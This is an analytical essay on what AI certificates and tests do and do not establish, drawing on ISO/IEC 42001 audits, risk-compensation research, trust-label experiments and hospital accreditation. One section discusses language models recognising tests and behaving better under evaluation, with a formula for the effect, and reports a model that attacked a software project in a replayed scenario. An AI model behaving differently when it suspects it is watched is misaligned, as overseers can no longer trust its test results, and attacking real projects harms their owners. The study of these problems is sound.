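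Memory is even harder for a certificate to cover. Some AI agents store notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. A dishonest customer might persuade a support agent to record that refunds under 500 euros need no approval. The agent could then apply this false rule to everyone, even though the model, its version number and its tools had not changed since the test.

To stay within the scope of a test, a deployer needs to know which model was tested and which tools, documents and stored notes were present. RDW approved a specific version of Tesla's software on a specific generation of hardware, and for a car those two details cover much of what a deployer needs to know. An equivalent description of an office agent could be out of date within hours, because its tools, documents and notes can change during the day.

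### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

People misread management-system certificates as certifying an AI system rather than the way an organisation manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023) is an international standard for the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, whatever its size. It does not set a maximum rate of harmful answers or a minimum score on any test.

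The organisation makes most of the substantive choices itself. It draws the boundary of the management system and sets the criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then chooses controls to limit the risks and compares them with a list in the standard. It can leave out a listed control if it documents a justification, and its own designated managers approve the remaining risk. Two companies could in principle both earn the certificate even if one tolerated dangerous advice in one conversation in a million and the other in one in a thousand.

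NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist India's accreditation board uses to examine certification bodies, reproduces the international requirements for auditors. These include ISO/IEC 42006, the additional rules for AI published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Auditors first review documents to understand how the management system is designed. In the second stage, they check whether the system works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

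The auditors gather evidence through interviews, observation, and reviews of documents and records. They may do more, but the rules do not require them to query the client's chatbot. They work from samples, and according to a note in the checklist, the audit is not a legal compliance audit.

The client still has to assess what its AI could do to individuals and to society. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client has identified the controls it needs. Auditors return at least once a year, and the client must renew the certificate every three years. A company that goes through this process is less likely to release a chatbot without considering its risks, but finding out whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice requires testing the chatbot itself.

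The clauses that NABCB reproduces are meant to prevent this confusion. They require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and they bar clients from using it to imply that the certification body has certified a product. Announcements by three certified companies vary in how closely they keep to this distinction.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced certification of its management system and presented it as validation of its framework for handling risk. Elmer (2025), in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, made larger claims for ServiceNow, which sells business software. CMiC (2026), which makes software for construction firms, obtained a certificate for the management system behind one chatbot, AL.

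| Announcement | What the certificate covers | Wording in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | "further assurance" of a "strong commitment to AI safety" |
| Elmer, for ServiceNow | The management system supporting ServiceNow AI | "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards" |
| CMiC | The management system for the chatbot AL | "certified AI chatbot" |

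Anthropic's wording stays fairly close to the scope, since a commitment belongs to an organisation. Elmer moves from the management system to the product. The article refers to "certified AI services" and tells customers they can confidently use the platform for their most critical work. A footnote limits the scope to the management system, under a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. A statement of applicability lists the controls a company has chosen and explains any omissions. A customer would need to read the statement to know what the auditors had examined.

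CMiC's release correctly names the management system in its first sentence, but later uses the phrase "certified AI chatbot", which is hard to reconcile with the rule against implying that a product is certified. It then promotes the company's wider platform, including AI agents that reconcile accounts and match purchase orders, although the certificate it describes covers AL. A hurried reader could believe that an auditor had approved the agents too.

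Organisations draw similar conclusions from guidance that leads to no certificate. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined three frameworks for governing AI, from the US standards agency NIST, the British data-protection regulator and the European Commission. Many organisations treat them as security guides, although two of the three were written to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI. Five researchers reviewed the frameworks line by line and, with four industry experts who checked the results, identified 136 security concerns. The count depends on their judgement of what a security guide should contain. They say the frameworks have not failed at their original purposes.

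### Why criteria drift towards what is easy to verify

Reading too much into test results would do less damage if assessors tested the things people care about most. They have good reasons to test something else, because an assessor who fails a product must be able to defend the decision, and a second assessor ought to reach the same result. The audit rules that NABCB reproduces reflect this by requiring an auditor who finds a fault to record it against a specific requirement and identify the objective evidence. A missing risk assessment is easy to record in this way, but a suspicion that the client's staff fill in the forms without thinking is hard to record unless the auditor can turn it into evidence about a named clause.

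Researchers, too, are drawn to what is easy to measure. Much of the work on adversarial examples measures changes to pixels because such attacks are easy to construct and the distances roughly match what people can see. Cullen and colleagues criticize the field for testing its certificates on the same few image datasets, which may not resemble a deployer's own data. Lawmakers also choose convenient measures. New York City, for example, based its hiring-bias audits on selection rates, which anyone with the data can recalculate.

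Better verification can make people more likely to mistake a narrow test result for general safety. Some researchers are developing cryptographic and statistical methods that let a developer prove a specific claim about a model without giving outsiders full access to it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don’t Trust the Process* that these methods rest on unexamined assumptions, made when researchers turn a governance problem into something a computer can check. A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between the original problem and the version being checked. For example, a proof that a model scored 95 per cent on a fairness test may be flawless even if the test is a poor measure of fairness. The proof supports only the score, but the public may take it as evidence that the model is fair.

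The label usually stays as broad as the original goal, even when the test is narrower. Researchers set out to make classifiers robust, narrow the problem to small changes in pixels, and still call the result certified robustness. Readers would be less likely to overinterpret a more specific name, such as "certified stability under small pixel changes", but it would probably attract less interest.

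A narrow criterion that a scheme can enforce is usually better than a broad one that it can't, provided the certificate states that narrow criterion. An assessor who may pass a system for being "responsible" can pass almost any system, and nobody can show afterwards that the decision was wrong. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* lists under-defined processes and thin guidance among the main causes of the gaps it found.

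### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. A car's brakes work the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A language model may detect clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible story, a file called "eval" or a company with no customers, and it may behave differently as a result.

If a faulty model recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, the chance of catching the fault falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *a*). If the chatbot in the earlier example recognises half the tests, a pass lowers the risk of dangerous advice from 10 per cent to about 6.3 per cent, instead of 2.2. If it recognises nine in ten, the risk after a pass is 9.3 per cent, so the assessor has learned almost nothing.

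Recent models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more such signs than before, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether they had become safer or behaved well because they suspected a test.

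However, a model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. In some replays, the institute also told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and this did not lower the attack rate. If the model had attacked only because it took the exercise for a game, the rate should have fallen. The formula above therefore describes a bad case, in which the model behaves well in every test it recognises.

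Kasneci and Kasneci draw a similarly limited lesson from laboratory studies of models that behave strategically. They conclude that good behaviour under one set of tools, incentives and monitoring may not carry over to another, not that models in ordinary use are deceptive. An assessor can look for this problem by comparing a model's behaviour in tests where its output mentions being tested with its behaviour in the other tests, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

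### When safety properties go together

Reading a narrow result broadly can be defended, because nobody can test everything and one good sign often predicts others. A restaurant with a clean kitchen probably also keeps its fish cold. If AI systems that do well on one safety property tend to do well on the rest, a single test is a sensible guide that takes little effort.

The correlations described earlier support this only for tests that closely resemble each other, such as the two benchmarks of harmful requests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied.

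Even a solid correlation may be of little use to a buyer if general ability produces it, as the work on safetywashing suggests it sometimes does. Suppose two safety tests have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. Among models of equal ability, the correlation between the tests is then

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ −0.11.

A buyer can learn something about how models will do on the second test from their results on the first when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but next to nothing when comparing three of the strongest models, which is the more common problem for a large company. Ability is also a poor guide to safety when the danger grows with ability, as it does with help in writing malicious software.

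The argument for relying on management-system certificates is that careful organisations make safer products. This is plausible, and a buyer with no other information could reasonably prefer a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to a similar one without it. But privacy seals once seemed to offer similar reassurance, and Edelman found that websites with seals were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without. Settling the question for AI would require a similar comparison of how often products fail at certified and uncertified companies of similar size.

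## Whether people take less care when told that a system is safe

Reading too much into a certificate does harm only if somebody checks less because of it. Road safety researchers have argued for fifty years about whether people take less care when they feel better protected, which they call risk compensation. Most of their evidence concerns seat belts, brakes and helmets, which protect people whether or not anybody believes in them, whereas a certificate can only work by changing what people think and do. Since 2023, several teams have run experiments on certificates for AI systems. These experiments address the question more directly but are shorter and more artificial than the road studies.

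### Why a safer car might not save lives

In the late 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective equipment in new cars. In a 1975 paper, "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation", the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths.

Peltzman reasoned that drivers want to be safe but also want to arrive soon. If a belt makes a crash less harmful, fast driving costs the driver less, and a driver who weighs the two will do more of it. A toy version shows how far this could go. Let *v* be the driver's speed, *A*/*v* the cost of the time the trip takes, and *BLv*² the expected harm from crashing, where *L* is the harm a crash would do and *A* and *B* are constants. The total cost is lowest at

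*v* = (*A* / 2*BL*)<sup>1/3</sup>.

If a new device halves *L*, this driver goes 26 per cent faster. Expected harm falls by 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at the old speed, so the extra speed cancels about 59 per cent of the benefit. If the value of speed instead grows with its logarithm, the extra speed cancels all of it. We can therefore expect self-interested drivers to compensate to some degree, but we need data to know how much.

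The driver in this example still ends up safer, but a pedestrian, who has no belt, faces 59 per cent more danger from the faster car. Certificates can similarly benefit one person and harm another. An employer who stops checking a certified hiring tool saves time, while applicants suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

To measure the effect, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths in the years before the rules and projected it forward. The model allowed for factors such as income, drinking and the number of young drivers. Engineering studies implied that actual deaths would be well below the projection, but they were close to it. Fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than projected, and Peltzman judged the offset "virtually complete".

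The projection is the weak point. Leon Robertson reanalysed the data in 1977 and found numerous errors. The model also failed to predict death rates from before regulation, so it cannot show that the rules had no effect. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the start of regulation and 2012, and vehicle standards accounted for most of the drop.

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a stronger claim in 1982. He proposed that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to stay at it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The target depends on what the person expects to gain and lose by taking risks and by being careful. On this theory, called risk homeostasis, better brakes cannot lower the accident rate for long because they don't change the target. An insurance discount for accident-free drivers could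 lower the rate because it gives them a reason to accept less risk.

Wilde's favourite evidence came from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent and returned to normal over about six weeks, while deaths took around two years to return to their old level. Wilde argued that the roads felt more dangerous, so people took more care until they got used to the change. But if drivers held their risk constant, claims should not have fallen. Wilde could answer that drivers had overestimated the danger, though a theory is hard to test if any change in accidents can be put down to misperception. The long fall in American road deaths is another problem for the theory, particularly because the figure is per head, so people could have cancelled the gain by driving more.

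The best-known experiment in Wilde's favour took place in Munich, where some taxis in a fleet had anti-lock brakes and the rest, otherwise identical, had ordinary ones. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more crashes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Observers posing as passengers also found that drivers of these taxis cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

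This is good evidence that the drivers changed their behaviour, since the researchers watched them do it. It is weaker evidence for a general law, because taxi drivers have a financial reason to hurry and could feel the new brakes working every day. Later results for anti-lock brakes were mixed. A 2004 study found that they reduced crashes between vehicles by 18 per cent but increased run-off-road crashes by 35 per cent. In 2010, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37 per cent less likely to be in a fatal crash, although careful riders may have been more likely to buy them.

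### How much of the benefit people give back

Outside the cases that made the theory famous, people rarely take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. Under a seat-belt law, belt use in the Canadian province of Newfoundland rose from 16 to 77 per cent, while it barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers measured drivers' speed, following distance, behaviour at amber lights and willingness to turn left across traffic in both provinces. The trends were similar, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways after the law, the opposite of what Peltzman would have predicted.

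Cyclists do not seem to ride much more dangerously in helmets either. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of the question in 2019. Two supported risk compensation, three gave mixed results and 18 found no support for it, including ten in which helmet wearers rode more safely. Careful people may be more likely to wear helmets, so comparing wearers with non-wearers can hide some compensation. One experiment avoided this problem by having the same people ride with and without a helmet. Those who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way, but those who did rode more slowly without it, apparently because they had learned to rely on it.

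During the Covid-19 pandemic, some officials worried that masks would make people careless about washing their hands. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau looked for evidence of this effect, known as risk compensation, in a 2020 BMJ paper. They found six mask trials, covering more than 2,000 households, that had also recorded hand hygiene. Masks did not reduce it, and in two of the trials the people given masks reported washing more often. None of the trials was designed to test for risk compensation, and people may exaggerate how often they wash. They warned that the theory could do harm if officials withheld a useful protection for fear of a reaction that had rarely been observed.

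Compensation can be measured as the share of a safety measure's benefit that people offset by taking less care. If a measure would prevent 20 deaths with behaviour unchanged but actually prevents 15, people have offset a quarter of the benefit. When researchers find an offset, it is usually less than half. If the company in the earlier chatbot example cut its monitoring from 60 to 50 per cent after the pass, it would be within that range, offsetting about 42 per cent of the reduction in expected harm that the certificate made possible.

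A partial offset is the sensible default assumption for certificates too: expect people to relax somewhat, and do not assume that they will relax so much that certifying was pointless. The exceptions matter, though, and James Hedlund, who reviewed the field in 2000 for the journal *Injury Prevention*, offers a way to predict them. Hedlund concluded that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure only if

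- they notice it,
- it affects them, physically or in how they feel,
- they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and
- they are free to change it.

An energy-absorbing steering column fails at the start, because drivers cannot tell it is there. Anti-lock brakes in a taxi meet every condition.

A certificate for an AI system often meets all of Hedlund's conditions. The supplier advertises it, it reassures the buyer, and checking is tedious work that people are glad to drop. An employee who reviews a chatbot's answers can read them less carefully without anybody noticing. By these conditions, the employee should relax more than a cyclist with a new helmet. A member of the public who never sees the certificate shouldn't react at all. A driver has less freedom to relax if the car switches off its assistance whenever the driver looks away.

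Drivers who take more risks because their brakes are better are responding to a real improvement in the car, which some of them have felt. A certificate, by contrast, is a statement, and people can relax just as much when it covers something irrelevant to the danger they face. Studies usually find that reduced care offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit, but that finding comes from measures that had a real benefit. It therefore puts no upper limit on the harm when people read too much into a pass.

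### An experiment on vigilance

Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues came closest to testing this with AI, in a study for the April 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The figures below come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. They are provisional because they have not been checked against the conference paper.

The team asked 644 people online to work with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. The system was certified for some people and uncertified for others, and its reliability also varied. Before using it, people rated their trust in the certified system at 3.53 on average, against 3.19 for the uncertified one. Their vigilance was lower with the certified system, at 3.67 against 3.87.

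Vigilance fell, as one would expect from risk compensation, but the drop was small. The summary does not state the scale, but if it ran from 1 to 5, the drop was 5 per cent of the range. The vigilance score may also not measure effort. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, earlier work led by Wischnewski, describes a questionnaire that treats vigilance as one component of trust, alongside others such as ability and integrity. If the new study used that questionnaire or something like it, the figures show how watchful people felt they needed to be before they had anything to watch.

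Once people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability mattered most. When a certified system performed badly, people were more disappointed than when an uncertified one did, so their trust fell further.

This is reassuring for systems whose mistakes are easy to see, because someone who sees a certified system make three obvious errors will probably start checking again. It is less reassuring for a tool that screens job applications, because an employer seldom learns that a rejected candidate would have been excellent. Without visible errors to correct the first impression, the certificate's effect could last much longer than it did in the experiment.

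The summary also reports that people working with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. The measure, called relative AI reliance, is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. This result does not by itself show that certificates help, because a person who accepts every suggestion without reading it would get a perfect score.

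To know whether the certificate improved judgement, we also need cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Suppose 100 people start with a wrong answer and get correct advice, and another 100 start with a right answer and get wrong advice. If a certificate makes ten more people in each group follow the AI, ten answers improve and ten get worse. OwnYourAI gives no figures for the second group, so the result could mean better judgement or just more compliance.

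### Labels that raised trust

Other experiments asked about trust and willingness to use a system, without measuring vigilance. Two of them found that labels clearly raise both.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports a survey of 302 people chosen to match the Swiss population by age and sex. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real certificate, the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same two systems again as if both had received it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use an AI hiring system rose from 36 to 64.

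The same people answered before and after a presentation of the label, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation behind the label, paid 2,500 francs towards recruiting participants but had no part in the design or analysis.

The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and include requirements such as encrypting data in transit and keeping the service running. In interviews with 12 other people, some complained that the label gave no measure of accuracy and warned that it could encourage "blind trust". Only 55 per cent of the survey's participants thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet 71 per cent said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it carried the label. So at least some participants said the label would make them more likely to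 accept a decision even though they did not think it addressed their concerns.

Interviewees also misunderstood some of the criteria. Eleven of the 12 had roughly the right idea of what "security" covered, but only two had expected "fair user interaction" to mean what it did.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of label experiments. In the first study, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to evaluate applications. Half saw a label for "trustworthy AI". The label raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence in the system's competence, by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and raised intention to use such a system by 1.10 points.

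A second study, with 232 people, compared the plain label with one that also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. The plain label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and the longer one by 2.63, although the list didn't show how well MyJob had met any of the requirements.

The third study, of 846 people representative of the British population, is the best guide to the size of the effect. It used the longer label and found a gap of 0.79 points in cognitive trust (5.06 against 4.27) and 0.64 in intention to use (4.04 against 3.40). The gap was about as large for a system that recommended songs as for one that judged job applications. Scharowski et al. had found somewhat larger gains for high-stakes uses. Higher stakes did not make people more resistant to the label in either experiment, though people have the most reason to check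 beyond a label when a mistake could hurt them badly.

In the third study, people who did not see a label instead read that MyJob "has not received a certification label". Uncertified products don't ordinarily carry such a notice, so part of the gap may come from distrust of the unlabelled system rather than trust in the labelled one.

The team tested for that kind of distrust. Everyone rated two systems, one of which never had a label. People whose other system had a label gave the unlabelled one 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 from people who saw no labels. If people become warier of uncertified systems when certified ones are available, certificates may shift some vigilance onto uncertified systems as well as reduce it overall, which could be useful if those systems really are worse. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the systems were shown in random order, and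 about half of the first group rated the unlabelled system before they had seen the label on the other one.

### Labels that made no difference

Two other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of trust seal for AI systems. The seals generally did not affect trust, but people who trusted the institution that issued the seal did trust the system more. Participants most wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, although the seals that promised it were the ones they understood least.

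Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, followed this up with a hypothetical investment. They asked 520 people in Germany to suppose they had inherited 100,000 euros and could let an adviser at an online bank invest as much of it as they liked. The first group had a robo-adviser (an automated investment service) with no information about its quality. The second group's robo-adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. The bank promised the third group a mathematical proof that their robo-adviser worked as intended. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

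| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

None of the differences between the three AI advisers was statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues see a hint in the sums invested that people acted on the proof without reporting more trust, but individual answers varied too widely to establish whether they did. The certificate's true effect on the sum invested could plausibly be anything from about 5,000 euros less to 10,000 euros more. The estimate for trust is more precise, and any increase was probably no more than about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

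Certification and proof did affect how well people thought they understood the adviser. That rating rose from 2.95 with no information to 3.16 with a certificate and 3.30 with a proof, and the difference between no information and a proof was statistically significant. The participants had received only a few sentences about the proof. Feeling that they understand a system after being told so little could lead people to stop asking questions about it, although the experiment did not test that.

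The researchers then told half the participants that the investment had gained 10 per cent a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year, with market conditions given as part of the reason. People who heard about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who heard about a loss. This single run of results, which was partly luck, changed opinions far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof did. The bacteria study found a disappointment effect, but here there was no clear sign that a loss lowered opinions of the certified AI advisers more than of the uncertified one.

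### Why the experiments disagree

The trust results are easier to compare as shares of each scale's full range.

| Experiment | People compared | Change in trust with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski et al., high-stakes uses | 302, before and after | +9% |
| Scharowski et al., low-stakes uses | 302, before and after | +7% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first study | 128 | +16% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second study, longer label | 232, across three groups | +44% |
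| de Almeida and colleagues, third study | 846 | +13% |
| Tausch and colleagues, certified robo-adviser | 259 | −2.5%, not significant |

The longer label cannot fully explain why the 44 per cent figure stands out, because the plain label in the same study also did more than twice as well as it had in the first study. It is safer to set that figure aside, but the difference between a gain of about a tenth of the scale in some experiments and no gain in another still needs explaining.

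Earlier research on website seals produced similar contradictions. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, argue that the findings are inconsistent because a seal's effect depends on circumstances. Some of the same researchers had proposed a "trust tipping point", above which people already trust a site enough that a seal adds nothing. The Swiss results fit this idea, since labels helped most where trust began lowest. But it does not explain the robo-adviser result, because trust in the unlabelled robo-adviser was 54 per cent of the way up the scale, almost the same as trust in the unlabelled systems in the British study.

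Trust in the issuer doesn't explain it either. Germans know TÜV well, while the British participants heard only that the issuer was "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness".

The wording of the labels is a more plausible explanation. British participants read that experts had verified that the system met the criteria for trustworthy AI, which is close to an instruction to trust it. German participants read that the certificate covered standards and processes and "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". If they took that sentence seriously, their lack of reaction was a sensible response to a narrow certificate. The two experiments also differed in country, task and much else, so this explanation is a guess until someone runs an experiment that changes only the wording.

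There is other evidence that people pay attention to a certificate's scope when they are shown it. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that for high-risk uses people put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the development process or the management system. Some of the announcements of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates blurred this distinction. For low-risk uses, the management-system certificate worked best. Self-certification had a negligible effect on trust, so people also noticed who issued the certificate.

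### Trusting a system and checking it

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the assumption that people who trust a system more always check it less. If the assumption is wrong, all these experiments are weaker evidence about vigilance. The assumption grew out of studies in which a person accepts or overrides a single recommendation, often with no practical way to verify it at the time. Someone using a chatbot can rephrase the question, ask for another answer or look the fact up elsewhere, and may do so out of habit while still trusting the chatbot.

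In the robo-adviser study, trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much money people handed over, even though the two questions came close together and nothing was at stake. The link between a trust rating and how carefully someone reads the two-hundredth AI-written report of the month is probably even weaker.

If certificates do make people relax, one remedy is to tell them to stay sceptical. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested this in a 2025 study described by TRR 318, their research centre at Paderborn University. Participants in two experiments sorted images with advice from an AI. They assigned geometric shapes to categories in one experiment and judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated in the other. The researchers told some participants to question every piece of advice and gave the others neutral instructions. They then made the advice worse as each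 experiment went on.

Telling people to be sceptical did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. It hardly changed how they used the advice. But their trust fell as errors made the advice worse, and it did not fully recover when the advice improved.

Whatever the reason for the Paderborn result, general scepticism can make people's decisions worse. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right 80 times in 100. Someone who rejects ten of its answers at random will, on average, throw away eight right answers and correct two wrong ones. Rejecting answers helps in this example only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong, and a warning to doubt everything doesn't help people identify those. This is a reason to be wary of blanket warnings, but not of specific ones that point to a known weakness.

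Another limitation is that nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, who will rarely be responsible for monitoring an AI system. Professionals may react less to a certificate, or at least differently. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users had the more positive view of certification. The experts preferred checks after each update, whereas the lay users preferred annual ones. This only hints that expertise protects people from reading too much into a certificate, because the sample was small and nobody measured what the participants did at work.

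Online experiments also last only minutes, while attention is fresh and the label is new. A radiographer or a customer-service manager may use the same system for two years and come to rely more on its record than on its certificate. If the system rarely fails visibly, they may stop checking it whether or not it has a certificate. The label's effect could therefore disappear, or it could persist because the manager set a low rate of checking in the first week and never reconsidered it.

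A field experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could take staff who already review an AI system's output, tell a random half about its certificate, and plant known errors in the output both groups review for several months. They would measure vigilance by counting the errors each group caught, rather than by asking staff how much they trust the system. If staff normally catch 60 per cent of errors and the certificate lowers that to 50, a study with one planted error per person would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Planting more errors per person would reduce the number of people needed. The study would cost little compared with what is now spent on certification.

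## What organisations do after they pass

Hospitals have the longest records of what organisations do after they pass an inspection. Inspectors visit accredited hospitals every few years, and between visits staff write down much of what they do for each patient. By auditing those notes month by month, researchers can see whether care gets worse after the inspectors leave.

### Two hospitals in Abu Dhabi

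Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, followed a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi through accreditation by Joint Commission International (JCI), the international arm of the main American accreditor. JCI inspects a hospital every three years and calls the inspection a survey. They proposed that compliance with JCI's standards goes through four phases:

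1. Initiation. Compliance rises gradually as the hospital adopts the standards.
2. Presurvey. In the last three to six months staff know that the inspectors are coming, managers spend money on preparation, and compliance climbs to its peak.
3. Slump. Compliance drops when the inspectors leave and then drifts down.
4. Stagnation. Compliance wobbles around a plateau well above its starting level.

To test the idea, they fitted one straight line to the months before the survey and another to the months after it:

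*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the survey, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the survey).

Here *Y* is a measure of compliance and β₀ is its starting level. β₁ is the monthly gain before the survey, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop at the survey, and β₃ is the change in the monthly gain. The monthly gain after the survey is therefore β₁ + β₃.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O’Farrell, 2015) applied this to 27 measures at the same hospital, using 12,000 patient records from 2009 to 2012. After the survey in December 2009, the trend became significantly worse for 13 measures and better for one. Seven measures also got worse immediately, while two improved. Yet three years later average compliance was still about 90 per cent, about 20 percentage points higher than at the start.

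The count of worsening measures is less alarming than it sounds, because β₃ compares the trend after the survey with a steep climb that could not have lasted. Before the survey, the share of patients with completed anaesthesia consent forms rose by 5.02 points a month. The trend then changed by −4.95, so the share was still rising by 0.07 points a month. It counts as one of the 13 because its rise slowed. By the same calculation, at least 12 of the 13 were almost flat after the survey. The steepest fall among them, in how often staff reassessed patients' pain, was about a quarter of a point a month.

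Some of the sudden drops have a similar explanation. Six of the seven immediate declines were in percentages whose fitted lines had passed 100, which is impossible. The line for consent forms, for example, had reached about 115 per cent by the time of the survey, and the estimated drop of 15 points brought it back to 100. The averages plotted by Devkaran and O'Farrell do dip after the survey, so the slump was real, but it was probably smaller than the number of declining measures suggests. Devkaran and O'Farrell attribute it to staff having no incentive to keep improving when the next survey was three years away.

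In *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues tracked the second hospital, a public one with 650 beds, for eight years and three surveys. Compliance averaged 89.2 per cent before the first survey, in 2008, and 95.2, 96.3 and 97.4 per cent after the first, second and third. The trend declined significantly only after the first survey. Staff did not visibly rush to improve compliance before the later surveys, and compliance varied less after each one.

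Devkaran and colleagues conclude that a hospital that reaches a high level after its first survey will probably stay there. One hospital is weak evidence for this, particularly without an unaccredited hospital for comparison, because care might have improved over those eight years anyway. One of the researchers also worked in the hospital's quality department. But both hospitals fit the pattern in the road-safety studies, where people give up only part of a gain.

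Compliance here mostly means that somebody completed and recorded a form or an assessment. Only seven of the first hospital's 27 measures concerned results for patients, and its death rate did not change significantly. A study of 73 European hospitals, *The effect of certification and accreditation on quality management* (2014), similarly found that accredited and certified hospitals had better systems for patient safety, but their doctors were no more likely to follow the evidence when treating patients.

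### Whether patients do better

In the United States, Joint Commission inspectors visit hospitals unannounced every 18 to 36 months. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used these visits to study what happens to patients when staff know they are being watched. They compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

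Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points overall and 0.38 in major teaching hospitals. The overall gap amounts to about 1,750 deaths among the 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks, although the margin of error runs from about 150 to 3,200. When the team shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real gap was larger than 99.5 per cent of the gaps this produced.

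Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, an account from Harvard Medical School, that the gap closed soon after the inspectors left. It didn't seem to come from the things inspectors check, since infections caught in hospital were no rarer that week. The researchers guess that doctors and nurses were more alert. Accreditation can't explain the difference, because the hospitals were generally accredited in the other weeks too. The study suggests that staff in an accredited hospital are ordinarily somewhat less vigilant than they can be for a week, though it doesn't show whether they could keep that up for a year.

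Over longer periods, most of the evidence on accreditation is favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, found 15 studies that linked accreditation to better results for patients, five that found no difference, and none that found overall harm. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes in South Korean hospitals after they became accredited. However, better hospitals may comply more easily, and medicine improves over time, so these comparisons don't establish that accreditation caused the better results.

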